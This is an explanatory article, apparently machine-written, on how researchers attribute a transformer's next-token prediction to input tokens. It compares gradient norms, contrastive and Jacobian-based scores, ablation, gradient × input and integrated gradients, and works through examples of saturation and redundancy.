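# Locating the input tokens a transformer's prediction depends on: gradient norms, position effects, attention and ablation tests

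## What does it mean for a prediction to depend on an input token?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Input attribution is the attempt to measure how much each token of the prompt contributed to one such prediction. The result is usually one score per prompt token, and researchers can rank these scores or draw them as a heatmap over the text.

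Most models that generate text today are decoder-only transformers, a kind of neural network in which each position in the text has access only to itself and to earlier positions. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". A human reader would attribute this prediction mainly to "Eiffel" and partly to "Tower" and "city", but the model's calculation may depend on different words. To find out, we first have to define "depends", which requires some idea of how information gets from "Eiffel" to the end of the prompt.

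### From tokens to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens. A short common word such as "of" is a single token, while GPT-2's tokenizer cuts "Eiffel" into several. The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. That row is the token's input embedding, written $x_i$ for the token at position $i$. The row for "of" is the same in every prompt, so it holds no information about the other words in a particular prompt.

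The input embeddings then enter a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT2-XL and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it, has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both blocks add their output to the vector already at the position. The vector that results after layer $l$ is the hidden state $x_i^l$:

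$$x_i^l = x_i + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_i^k + \mathrm{MLP}_i^k\right)$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They avoid the common practice of calling the later vectors "embeddings" too, because part of the vector at one position often holds information about other tokens. This distinction matters for attribution because the hidden state at a position may contain information from anywhere earlier in the prompt, while an input embedding belongs to one token.

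Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each attention block has several heads working in parallel. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the hidden state there and compares it with a key vector from every position $j \le i$. A softmax function turns these comparisons into attention weights $a_{ij}$, positive numbers that sum to one, and the head's output is a weighted sum of transformed hidden states:

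$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{l-1} W_V W_O$$

The attention weights determine how much each position contributes to a head's output, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head passes on from it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please". The query at "please" matches the key of "order" best, the key of "refund" next, and its own key least, so most of what the head writes at "please" comes from the two words before it.

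The restriction $j \le i$ is the causal mask. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the hidden state at "Tower" can therefore contain information about "Eiffel" but not about "city", and only the final position can draw on the whole prompt. The MLP blocks work within one position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as refining and combining the information that attention has brought in. For example, once a head has copied "Eiffel" to the position of "Tower", an MLP there can process the two together. Layer order also limits what a head can use, so a head in layer 5 has no access to information first computed at "Tower" in layer 20.

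After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$ (most models normalize the vector first). This gives one number per vocabulary entry, the logit, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$z = x_n^L W_U, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The hidden states at all the other positions affect the probability of "Paris" only through what attention carried to the position of "of" before this last step.

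### Two ways for the final token to matter

The claim that "the final token matters most" is ambiguous because all the information the prediction uses has to pass through the final position. It may refer to the hidden state at that position late in the network, or to the input token at that position, which here is "of".

On the first reading, the claim is nearly true by construction. In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) removed or kept the hidden states of single tokens at a chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered social-science questions from the MMLU exam benchmark. The last token's hidden state became the most critical in the later layers. They connect this with the intuition that the last token is often the most relevant to the prediction, but the architecture would produce much the same result if the last token were a blank space.

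On the second reading, the claim is mostly false for this prompt. Replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changes the right answer to "Rome" but leaves the final token and its input embedding unchanged, so the information that separates Paris from Rome must come from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues make this point more generally. The last input embedding has one path down the residual stream to $W_U$ that passes through no layers, and this path can contribute only bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow which. These can help predict "Obama" after "Barack", but after "of" they can only favour the words that commonly follow "of", equally for both monuments.

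Experiments can locate the layer at which a hidden state starts to carry information from other tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) did this for words that Llama2-7B splits into two tokens. The experimenters paired words that share a second token and copied the activation of one component at a time, at the second position, from one word's run into the other's. Copying had no effect before layer 1, because the second position still held only its own token's embedding. Copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap between the two words on the experimenters' measure, more than any other single component at any layer. The same transfer of information from the first token to the second happens in ordinary two-word sequences, but its causal contribution there was about eight times smaller.

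Arithmetic shows most clearly that a model can compute its answer at a different position from the tokens the answer depends on. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers in a format whose final token is a space after the equals sign. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's hidden state with its average over many other sums containing that token, which erased what it had picked up from the particular numbers around it. The model still performed well, but its performance collapsed when they extended the replacement to a sixteenth layer. They then let only the final position attend to other tokens, and only for two layers. After that, it could attend only to itself and the beginning-of-text token. This reduced model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. The whole addition can therefore take place at the final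 position, even though the embedding of the space there contains none of the numbers. This does not hold for all arithmetic. On problems of the form A − B + C, the same reduced model solved only about 31% of those the full model got right.

The Alignment Forum post *recall and regurgitation in gpt2* gives a smaller piece of evidence about the Eiffel Tower itself. With the nearly identical prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", GPT2-XL gave "Paris" a probability of about 0.93, and adding random noise to the input embeddings of "Eiffel" cut this to about 0.1. Putting single hidden states from the clean run back into the noisy run (causal tracing) helped mainly in two places: at the last token of "Eiffel" in roughly layers 10 to 20, and at the final position from about layer 30 onward, when the information had largely moved there. This is one prompt in a replication with home-made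 code. The noise was about five times as strong as in the original work, and it produces vectors that never occurred in training. Still, the pattern fits what we would expect from the architecture.

The prediction also depends on the word "of". Without it, the prompt ends in "the city", where a comma or full stop could follow, and the probability of "Paris" may well drop sharply. The word "of" helps make a place name likely, while "Eiffel" determines which one, and a score computed for "Paris" alone mixes these two contributions. Ferrando and colleagues describe contrastive attribution, which helps separate them by explaining why the model favours one token over another, such as "Paris" over "Rome".

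### Sensitivity and the effect of removal

Suppose a researcher wants to explain one scalar output $f(\mathbf{x})$, such as the log-probability of "Paris". Here $\mathbf{x}$ stands for all the input embeddings together. The researcher can ask two different questions about the token at position $i$.

The *sensitivity* of the output to the token is the largest change that a tiny shift in its input embedding can cause, per unit of shift, with everything else held fixed:

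$$S_i = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{|f(\ldots, x_i + \delta, \ldots) - f(\mathbf{x})|}{\varepsilon}$$

The *effect of removal* is the change in the output when the token goes away altogether, through deletion or through replacement by something neutral:

$$\Delta_i = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}_{-i})$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the token was supporting "Paris", and a negative one that it was holding "Paris" back. Sensitivity has no sign.

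Sensitivity and removal can rank inputs in opposite orders even in a simple linear model. Let $y = 2a + 0.1b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 10$. The output is twenty times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, but setting $a$ to zero lowers $y$ by only 0.2, while setting $b$ to zero lowers it by 1. The rankings differ because the effect of removal depends on how far the input moves as well as on the slope.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) distinguished local attribution, which concerns infinitesimally small changes around the actual input, from global attribution, which concerns a feature's marginal effect against a baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the difference in a regression example, where plain gradients always gave variables with linear effects a relevance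 close to one, regardless of how much those variables contributed to the prediction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no map with one score per input can satisfy even weak versions of both the local and the global requirement, because even a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters.

Researchers have three common ways of ranking the tokens of a prompt:

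- A gradient norm measures sensitivity. It is the length of the gradient of the scalar output with respect to one token's input embedding, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for every token at once.
- Attention weights are by-products of the forward pass and so cost almost nothing. They describe how heads mix hidden states inside particular layers, which is neither sensitivity nor the effect of removal, and Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers have generally considered raw weights unfaithful as explanations.
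- Ablation measures the effect of removal directly: take a token out, run the model again, and compare. It needs at least one extra run per token, and the shortened prompt may be unlike anything in the training data.

### What the rankings are for

The most everyday use is debugging prompts. In *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024) present a tool that draws gradient-based scores over the text. They illustrate it with a restaurant recommender that runs on Google's Gemma models and has three worked examples in its prompt. For a test user who likes cheese but can't eat eggs, the model suggests that a quiche is worth trying. The heatmap for that recommendation highlights a line from one of the worked examples, the analysis of an onion soup for someone who dislikes onions. That line is correct, but the next one tells the person to try the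 soup, probably because of a copy-and-paste slip. The scores directed the developer to text next to the error, and the developer found the error by reading. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that most such methods do not causally predict what a model will do, so the tool lets the developer edit the prompt and run it again.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga et al., 2026) reviews evidence that transformers favour early and recent tokens across tasks, even when the words are scrambled. The first line of a prompt may therefore be bright in such a heatmap because it comes first.

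Attribution can also reveal that a prediction depends on tokens that should not affect it. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) used a gradient norm to trace LLaMA-3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the token "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South". They take this as a sign of potential political bias. However, Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which popular attribution methods showed limited ability to detect spurious correlations that the investigators did not already suspect.

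A third use is to decide where to look before a more laborious investigation. Circuit analysis tries to find the small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that together perform a task, typically by replacing their outputs one after another and measuring the change in the prediction. Researchers have to design prompt templates and matching counterfactual prompts for each task, and judge the results by hand. The search can be automated, but this needs a forward pass for every element tested, which Ferrando and colleagues call impractical for large models. Ranking the tokens first takes little compute and narrows the search. If "Eiffel" scores high and "is" scores near zero, the researcher starts with the components that write to or read from the position of "Eiffel". If the ranking wrongly puts a position at the bottom, the researcher may never test it.

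## How is a gradient norm computed for each token?

To get a gradient norm for every token of the Eiffel Tower prompt, a researcher needs to run the model forward once and backward once. The procedure has four steps:

1. Look up the input embedding of each token and run the model forward from these vectors to the logits.
2. Choose the scalar output $f(\mathbf{x})$, for example the logit of "Paris".
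3. Run a backward pass. Automatic differentiation software applies the chain rule layer by layer, from $f$ back to the input embeddings. This gives a gradient $g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f$ at each position, a vector with as many entries as the embedding.
4. Take the length of each $g_i$ as the score of token $i$.

The gradient at "Eiffel" accounts for every path from that embedding to the output, including paths through later positions. The backward pass stops at the embeddings because the step before them is a table lookup by token number, which has no derivative. When a word occurs several times in the prompt, each occurrence needs its own copy of the embedding, because otherwise the software adds their gradients together.

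The backward pass takes little time. For one translation example, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass on a single NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics card. They had switched off parameter gradients, which are needed for training but not for attribution. At the same forward-pass speed, removing the tokens of a 50-token prompt one at a time would take about 3.5 seconds without batching.

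The method comes from image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, differentiated the score of an image class with respect to every pixel of a photograph. In a linear function of the pixels, the weights show how much each pixel matters, and the gradient gives the weights of the best linear approximation to the score near the actual image. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, because small changes to these pixels affect the score most. An object-locating system built on these gradients had a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although they had not trained their network on object locations. Jiwei Li and colleagues brought the method to language in 2016, and Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*,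 applied it to next-token prediction in GPT-2.

### What the length of the gradient measures

Suppose we shift the embedding of token $i$ by a small vector $\delta$ and leave the other embeddings alone. To first order, the output changes by the dot product of the gradient and the shift, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

$$|f(\ldots, x_i + \delta, \ldots) - f(\mathbf{x})| \approx |g_i \cdot \delta| \le \|g_i\|_2\, \|\delta\|_2$$

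The two sides are equal when $\delta$ points along $g_i$. The largest first-order change from a shift of length at most $\varepsilon$ is therefore $\varepsilon \|g_i\|_2$, so the L2 norm of the gradient equals the sensitivity $S_i$ defined in the previous section. For example, if a two-entry embedding had gradient (3, 4), the norm would be 5. To first order, a shift of length 0.01 along the gradient would raise the output by 0.05, while a shift of the same length along (4, −3) would leave it unchanged.

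This is a worst case, and shifts in most directions change the output much less. For a shift in a random direction, the root-mean-square change is $\varepsilon\|g_i\|_2/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the embedding. GPT2-XL has $d = 1600$, so a typical random shift changes the output by about a fortieth of the maximum. This factor is the same for every token in the prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

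*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses this bound to study pairs of prompts with the same meaning. If the gradient norm multiplied by the distance between the two inputs is small, the model must give the next token nearly the same log-probability in both cases, as long as the inputs are close enough for the first-order approximation to hold. A large product does not imply a large change, because the step from one wording to the other may be nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

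### Logit, log-probability or probability

In step 2, the researcher can differentiate either the logit or the softmax probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw class score, the counterpart of a logit, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. They gave this reason for a related technique, which generates an image that maximizes a class score. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) favors the softmax output for explaining a classifier's decision, because differentiating it shows why the model chose one class over the others.

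For a language model, we can work out the difference exactly. Let $y$ be the target token. Since $\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$, differentiating gives

$$\nabla_{x_i} \log p_y = \nabla_{x_i} z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla_{x_i} z_v$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of the target's logit minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. Suppose shifting a token's embedding raises every logit by the same amount. The softmax then gives the same probabilities as before. The token still gets a high score if the scalar output is the logit of "Paris", but it gets a score of zero if the scalar output is the log-probability.

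*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses a more extreme choice, the sum of all the logits in the vocabulary, averaged over the last 20 positions. This sum changes when every logit rises by the same amount, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but not when the logit for "Paris" rises by five and the logit for "Rome" falls by five. It may still work for comparing average influence at different distances, which is the paper's purpose, but it is a poor choice for explaining a particular prediction.

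Using the gradient of the probability instead of the log-probability only multiplies the gradient by $p_y$, because $\nabla p_y = p_y \nabla \log p_y$. Within one prompt, $p_y$ is the same at every position, so both gradient norms rank the tokens identically.

They differ once a researcher averages scores over many prompts to get an influence profile. Collecting the target's own terms in the formula above gives

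$$\nabla_{x_i} \log p_y = (1 - p_y)\Big(\nabla_{x_i} z_y - \sum_{v \ne y} \frac{p_v}{1 - p_y} \nabla_{x_i} z_v\Big)$$

The bracket compares the target's logit with the average of its rivals. If this comparison has a gradient of length 1 in each of three prompts, the scores are as follows:

| Probability of the target | Norm using log-probability | Norm using probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
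| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

An average of raw log-probability scores depends mostly on prompts where the model gave the target a low probability, while an average of raw probability scores depends mostly on prompts where that probability was near 0.5. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) notes the first effect for gradients with respect to the hidden state.

Herasimchyk and colleagues take the gradient of the probability of the model's top prediction, average the raw norms over 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens, and then scale the averaged profile to sum to one. Prompts with a nearly certain prediction therefore count for little in their profiles. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) instead uses the log-probability of the token that actually came next in the text, and scales each profile to sum to one before averaging. Scaling each profile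 first cancels the factor $p_y$, so probability and log-probability would give the same result. But it also makes a prompt in which every gradient is tiny count as much as one in which some are large.

### Comparing the target with one rival

The log-probability compares the target with all its rivals at once, so it mixes decisions about part of speech, number, tense and meaning. The contrastive gradient norm of Yin and Neubig isolates one decision by subtracting the logit of a chosen rival, or foil, $r$:

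$$S_i^{*} = \|\nabla_{x_i}(z_y - z_r)\|_1$$

The subscript 1 means the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The researcher can use either logits or log-probabilities here, because the softmax denominator cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, leaving the difference between the two logits.

The subtraction has to come before the norm. If the embedding of "of" affects the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" in exactly the same way, the two gradients cancel and "of" gets a contrastive score of zero. If the gradients at "Eiffel" are equal in length and opposite in direction, subtracting them gives a vector twice as long as either one, whereas subtracting their norms would give zero.

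A token's contrastive score depends on which alternative the target word is compared with. Yin and Neubig's example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". The word "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favours "barking" over "walking". They illustrate this with signed scores, which show whether a token raises or lowers the target. The gradient norm can't show this, because swapping "barking" and "crying" reverses the sign of the gradient but leaves every token's norm unchanged. A high contrastive norm therefore shows that the choice between the two words is sensitive to the token, but not which word the token supports.

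Yin and Neubig tested the method on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. In "Katherine can't help herself", the evidence against "himself" is "Katherine". They used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion, and checked how high each method ranked the tokens that determine which word is correct. The contrastive versions of the methods generally matched this evidence better than the ordinary ones, and for most methods the advantage was larger when the evidence was further from the target. Both versions of the gradient norm did worse than the other methods on the two measures based on rank. Yin and Neubig left the norm out of their study with human readers, partly because of these results and partly because it doesn't show whether a token counts for or against a prediction.

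A third measure, the sum of the scores on the evidence tokens, is hard to interpret here. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) dropped it because it favours the gradient norm, whose scores are never negative. The BLiMP test also assumes that a model relies on the word a grammarian would name, which may not be true.

Gradients take little compute, which allows experiments on a scale that would be impractical with ablation. Yin and Neubig compared frequent target words with 10,000 possible rivals, using 500 sentences per target, and grouped the rivals with similar contrastive scores. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "hers" and similar words. For the target "man", another contained inanimate nouns such as "ship", "glass" and "tree". So rivals of the same grammatical kind tended to produce similar patterns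 of sensitivity.

### The three Jacobian Scopes

Every scalar output so far, except the sum of all the logits, requires a target token. Liu and colleagues treat the gradient norm as part of a wider family of methods in which a target token is optional. Let $h$ be the hidden state at the final position after the last normalization, so that the logits are $z = hW_U$. The Jacobian $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of every entry of $h$ with respect to every entry of $x_i$. Computing it in full takes one backward pass per entry of $h$. In LLaMA-3.2 3B, $h$ has 3,072 entries, so this would take about 83 seconds at the speed above. Liu and colleagues instead choose a direction $v$, hold it fixed, and differentiate the scalar $v \cdot h$, which takes one backward pass. The length of the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is the largest first-order change in $v \cdot h$ that a unit-length shift in $x_i$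 can cause. Their three methods, called Jacobian Scopes, differ in the choice of $v$.

**Semantic Scope** uses the target token's column of $W_U$. The scalar output is then the target's logit, so the method is the same as the ordinary gradient norm.

**Fisher Scope** measures sensitivity of the whole predicted distribution. The natural measure of change is the KL divergence between the distributions before and after a shift, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Because zero is its minimum, its gradient there is zero for every token, and a first-order score would be useless. Liu and colleagues therefore use the second-order term, which depends on the Fisher information matrix

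$$F = W_U\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\right)W_U^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors of $F$ are directions in the space of $h$, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly movement in that direction changes the distribution. Averaged over random small shifts of $x_i$, the KL divergence is proportional to

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \|v_k^{\top} J_i\|_2^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the eigenvalue of the direction $v_k$. Fisher Scope keeps only the direction with the largest eigenvalue and scores each token by $\|v_1^{\top} J_i\|_2$.

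When only two candidate tokens have non-negligible probability, $F$ has one significant direction, the difference between their columns in $W_U$. Fisher Scope then ranks input tokens in the same order as the L2 norm of a contrastive gradient between the two candidates. With more candidates, one direction captures less of $F$. Over 1,000 passages with LLaMA-3.2 1B, Liu and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue made up about 37% of the total on average, and the largest ten about 65%. An input token that changes the distribution mainly along the omitted directions can get too low a score.

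Translating Dante's *Inferno* shows when a score without a target helps. LLaMA-3.2 3B assigns high probability to "world" as the translation of "mondo", so it is reasonable to explain that word's logit. For "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi" (roughly, "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind"), the model spreads its probability over words that would begin different phrasings. A score based on one of these words would explain an arbitrary choice among them.

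**Temperature Scope** measures how sensitive the model's confidence is to each input token. If the direction of $h$ is fixed, the logits are proportional to its length, so a longer $h$ gives a more sharply peaked distribution. The scalar output is therefore $\|h\|_2$, and $v$ is the unit vector along $h$. Liu and colleagues show that with the direction fixed, this ranks tokens exactly as the gradient of the distribution's entropy would.

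However, a real change to the prompt can't change the length of $h$ without also changing its direction. LLaMA models finish with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, as Ferrando and colleagues explain in their primer. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned number. The rescaled vectors all have practically the same length before this multiplication, so $h$ can become longer or shorter only by turning towards entries with larger or smaller learned numbers. Turning also changes which tokens the model favours, and Temperature Scope leaves out how this affects confidence.

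Liu and colleagues designed Temperature Scope for forecasting, where the model continues a series of two-digit numbers and spreads its prediction over neighbouring values. In one series from a chaotic system, the prediction formed a bell shape over about 20 numbers. Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. Semantic Scope, which targeted only the true next value, "84", didn't account for the other values in the prediction, and Fisher Scope gave weak scores to the early part of the series. All three used the same model and prompt. Liu and colleagues judged the Temperature map the best because it was the easiest to interpret, but that doesn't show it was the most accurate.

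### Which norm, and how to score a split word

The scalar output determines the gradient at each position, but turning that gradient into one score per word requires further choices, such as which norm to use. Yin and Neubig use the L1 norm, while Herasimchyk and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use L2. The two norms can rank tokens differently. For example, a gradient of (3, 0, 0, 0) has a norm of 3 under both, while a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2, so the token with the more spread-out gradient ranks first under L1 and second under L2.

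The L2 norm gives the largest first-order change in the output when the overall length of the embedding shift is limited, while the L1 norm gives it when the change to each entry is limited. L1 also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the embedding space changes L1 but not L2. For image maps, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among a pixel's red, green and blue channels. Those channels are meaningful axes, but single entries of an embedding usually have no obvious meaning, so L2 seems the safer default.

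Words that the tokenizer splits raise a similar problem. Suppose it cuts "Eiffel" into three pieces with gradient norms of 0.4 each, while "of" has a norm of 0.6. The sum for "Eiffel" is 1.2, which ranks it above "of", but the mean and the maximum are both 0.4, which ranks it below. The sum is the right bound if each piece may shift by the full $\varepsilon$. If the three pieces share a single shift of length $\varepsilon$, the bound uses the square root of the summed squares, about 0.69, which still ranks "Eiffel" first. Summing favours rare names and long words because they have more pieces, while averaging can hide one important piece among several unimportant ones. *GBC* (2026), which measures how strongly one AI agent's output depends on text from another, lists both the mean and the maximum of the L1 norms among its options, and describes the maximum as less affected by noise from irrelevant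 tokens. Researchers who rank words should state which rule they used.

### The effect of embedding length

A gradient norm measures change per unit of shift, and a shift of fixed size is a larger disturbance to a short embedding than to a long one. To see how much this can matter, take a function whose output depends only on the direction of its input, so that $f(cx) = f(x)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$, and then with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$, gives two results:

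$$\nabla f(cx) = \frac{1}{c}\nabla f(x), \qquad \nabla f(x) \cdot x = 0$$

If a function's output doesn't change with the length of its input vector, doubling that length halves the gradient. So if two embeddings point in the same direction and one is three times as long, the shorter one gets three times the score. Gradient × input, a common variant that takes the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, is always zero for such a function, even when the output depends strongly on the embedding's direction.

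Normalization layers are nearly functions of this kind. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that passing gradient × input scores back through LayerNorm multiplies their sum by $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the sum remains.

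A whole transformer follows these rules only in part. Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models normalize the input to each block, so the length of a token's embedding has almost no effect on the first attention block. But the residual stream carries the embedding forward without normalizing it, and each block adds its output to the stream. If the embedding of "Eiffel" were twice as long, it would make up a larger share of that sum, which would change the sum's direction and therefore the input to every later block. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so in GPT-2 the embedding's length affects the first block too.

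There is still some evidence of the rule in practice. Liu and colleagues scaled all the embeddings of a prompt down to about 1% of their size and found that the gradients were large, as the first equation suggests. Embeddings that small are very unlike those of real text, so the large gradients may have other causes. One can check whether embedding length affects the ranking of tokens by multiplying each gradient norm by the length of the token's embedding. This product bounds the first-order effect of shifting each embedding by the same fraction of its own length. If it ranks the tokens differently, the original ranking depended partly on embedding length.

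## Why can the gradient disagree with the effect of removing a token?

Suppose a researcher removes token $i$ by replacing its embedding $x_i$ with a neutral vector $x_i'$, such as a vector of zeros. Write $u_i = x_i - x_i'$ for the difference between the two. A Taylor expansion around the real prompt then gives the effect of removal as

$$\Delta_i = g_i \cdot u_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\, u_i^{\top} H_{ii}\, u_i + \ldots$$

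Here $H_{ii}$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the entries of $x_i$, which describes how the gradient changes as the embedding moves. The first term equals $\|g_i\|\,\|u_i\| \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the removal step. The gradient norm includes only $\|g_i\|$, so it leaves out the step's length, its direction and the effects of curvature.

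Direction alone can reverse a ranking of tokens by gradient norm. Suppose the gradient norm is 1.0 at "city" and 0.5 at "Eiffel", both removal steps have length 1, and the cosines are 0.1 and 0.8, respectively. To first order, removing "city" lowers the output by 0.1 and removing "Eiffel" lowers it by 0.4. If the cosine at "Eiffel" were −0.8, removing the token would raise the output by 0.4, but the gradient norm would still be 0.5.

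The expansion applies only when another vector replaces the token. Deleting the token also shifts every later token one position earlier, and no derivative with respect to a single embedding captures that shift.

### Saturation

A function saturates when its output levels off, so that further changes in the input hardly affect it. Take

$$f = \tanh(a) + 0.5b \quad \text{at } a = 3,\ b = 1.$$

The tanh function rises steeply near zero and flattens as its output approaches 1. At $a = 3$ its slope is about 0.01, while the slope with respect to $b$ is 0.5, so $b$ ranks far above $a$ by gradient. But setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by about 1.0, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it by only 0.5, so $a$ ranks first by removal.

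The local slope poorly predicts the effect of a step as large as removing $a$. The first-order Taylor estimate of that effect is 0.03, and adding the second-order term raises it to 0.12. Both estimates are far too small because the function is nearly flat at $a = 3$ and rises mostly much closer to zero.

Attention weights can saturate in the same way. If a head gives "Eiffel" a weight of 0.99, the derivative of that weight with respect to the head's comparison score for that token is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. A small change in the key at "Eiffel" therefore hardly affects the weight, but removing the token would shift nearly all of the head's attention to other tokens. The gradient can still reach "Eiffel" through the content that the head copies, so a saturated attention weight doesn't necessarily make the token's overall gradient score small.

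### Redundancy

Now suppose the prompt reads "The Eiffel Tower, which Parisians call the Iron Lady, is in the city of". Either "Eiffel" or "Parisians" might be enough to produce "Paris". A simple function with this property is

$$f = 1 - (1-a)(1-b) \quad \text{at } a = b = 1.$$

The slope is $1 - b$ with respect to $a$ and $1 - a$ with respect to $b$. Both slopes are zero because both inputs are 1. Setting only one input to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

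In this case the gradient and single-token removal agree, and both miss the prediction's dependence on the two tokens. A researcher who removed the tokens one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, because the effect appears only when both are removed.

No pair of scores can describe this function fully. Both scores must be zero to match the effect of removing each input alone, but they must sum to 1 to match the effect of removing both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that additive scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead, so "Eiffel" and "Parisians" would share one score.

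### Gradient × input and integrated gradients

The simplest fix is to use the first term of the expansion as the score. With zeros as the replacement, $u_i$ is $x_i$, and the score becomes $g_i \cdot x_i$, or gradient × input. This score has a sign and depends on both the length and the direction of the removal step. In the linear example from the first section, where sensitivity and removal ranked the two inputs in opposite orders, it equals the effect of removing each input. It assumes that the model stays close to linear between the real embedding and zero, and that a zero vector is a fair substitute for a missing token. Normalization layers make the first assumption less reliable, since they can bring the score close to zero.

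Some papers use the name "gradient times input" for a different score. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues multiply the gradient and the embedding entry by entry and take the L2 norm of the result, which ignores the signs of the products. If the products are 2 and −2, the norm is about 2.8, but the dot product is 0. The dot product is the correct first-order estimate of the effect of removing the token.

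Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, drops the assumption of linearity. It averages the gradient over a straight path from a baseline input $\mathbf{x}'$ to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}')\big)\, d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives the baseline, at $\alpha = 1$ the real prompt, and in between all the embeddings grow together. Under mild smoothness conditions the scores add up to $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$, a property known as completeness. The two examples come out as follows, with zero as the baseline:

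| Score | Saturation: $a$, $b$ | Redundancy: $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one input | 1.0, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.01, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.03, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| The same with each input's own curvature added | 0.12, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Integrated gradients handles saturation because the path crosses the steep part of the tanh curve. In the redundancy example, it divides the joint effect equally, since each slope is $1 - \alpha$ along the path and averages one half. These equal shares are useful, but they aren't the effect of removing either input, because the method divides up the difference in output between the real prompt and an empty one. It can therefore disagree with single-token removal even when it works perfectly.

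### What happens on the path in a language model

Integrated gradients assumes that the model's behaviour along the path is informative. A photograph at half brightness still looks like a photograph, but halving every embedding in a sentence produces an input unlike anything the model was trained on.

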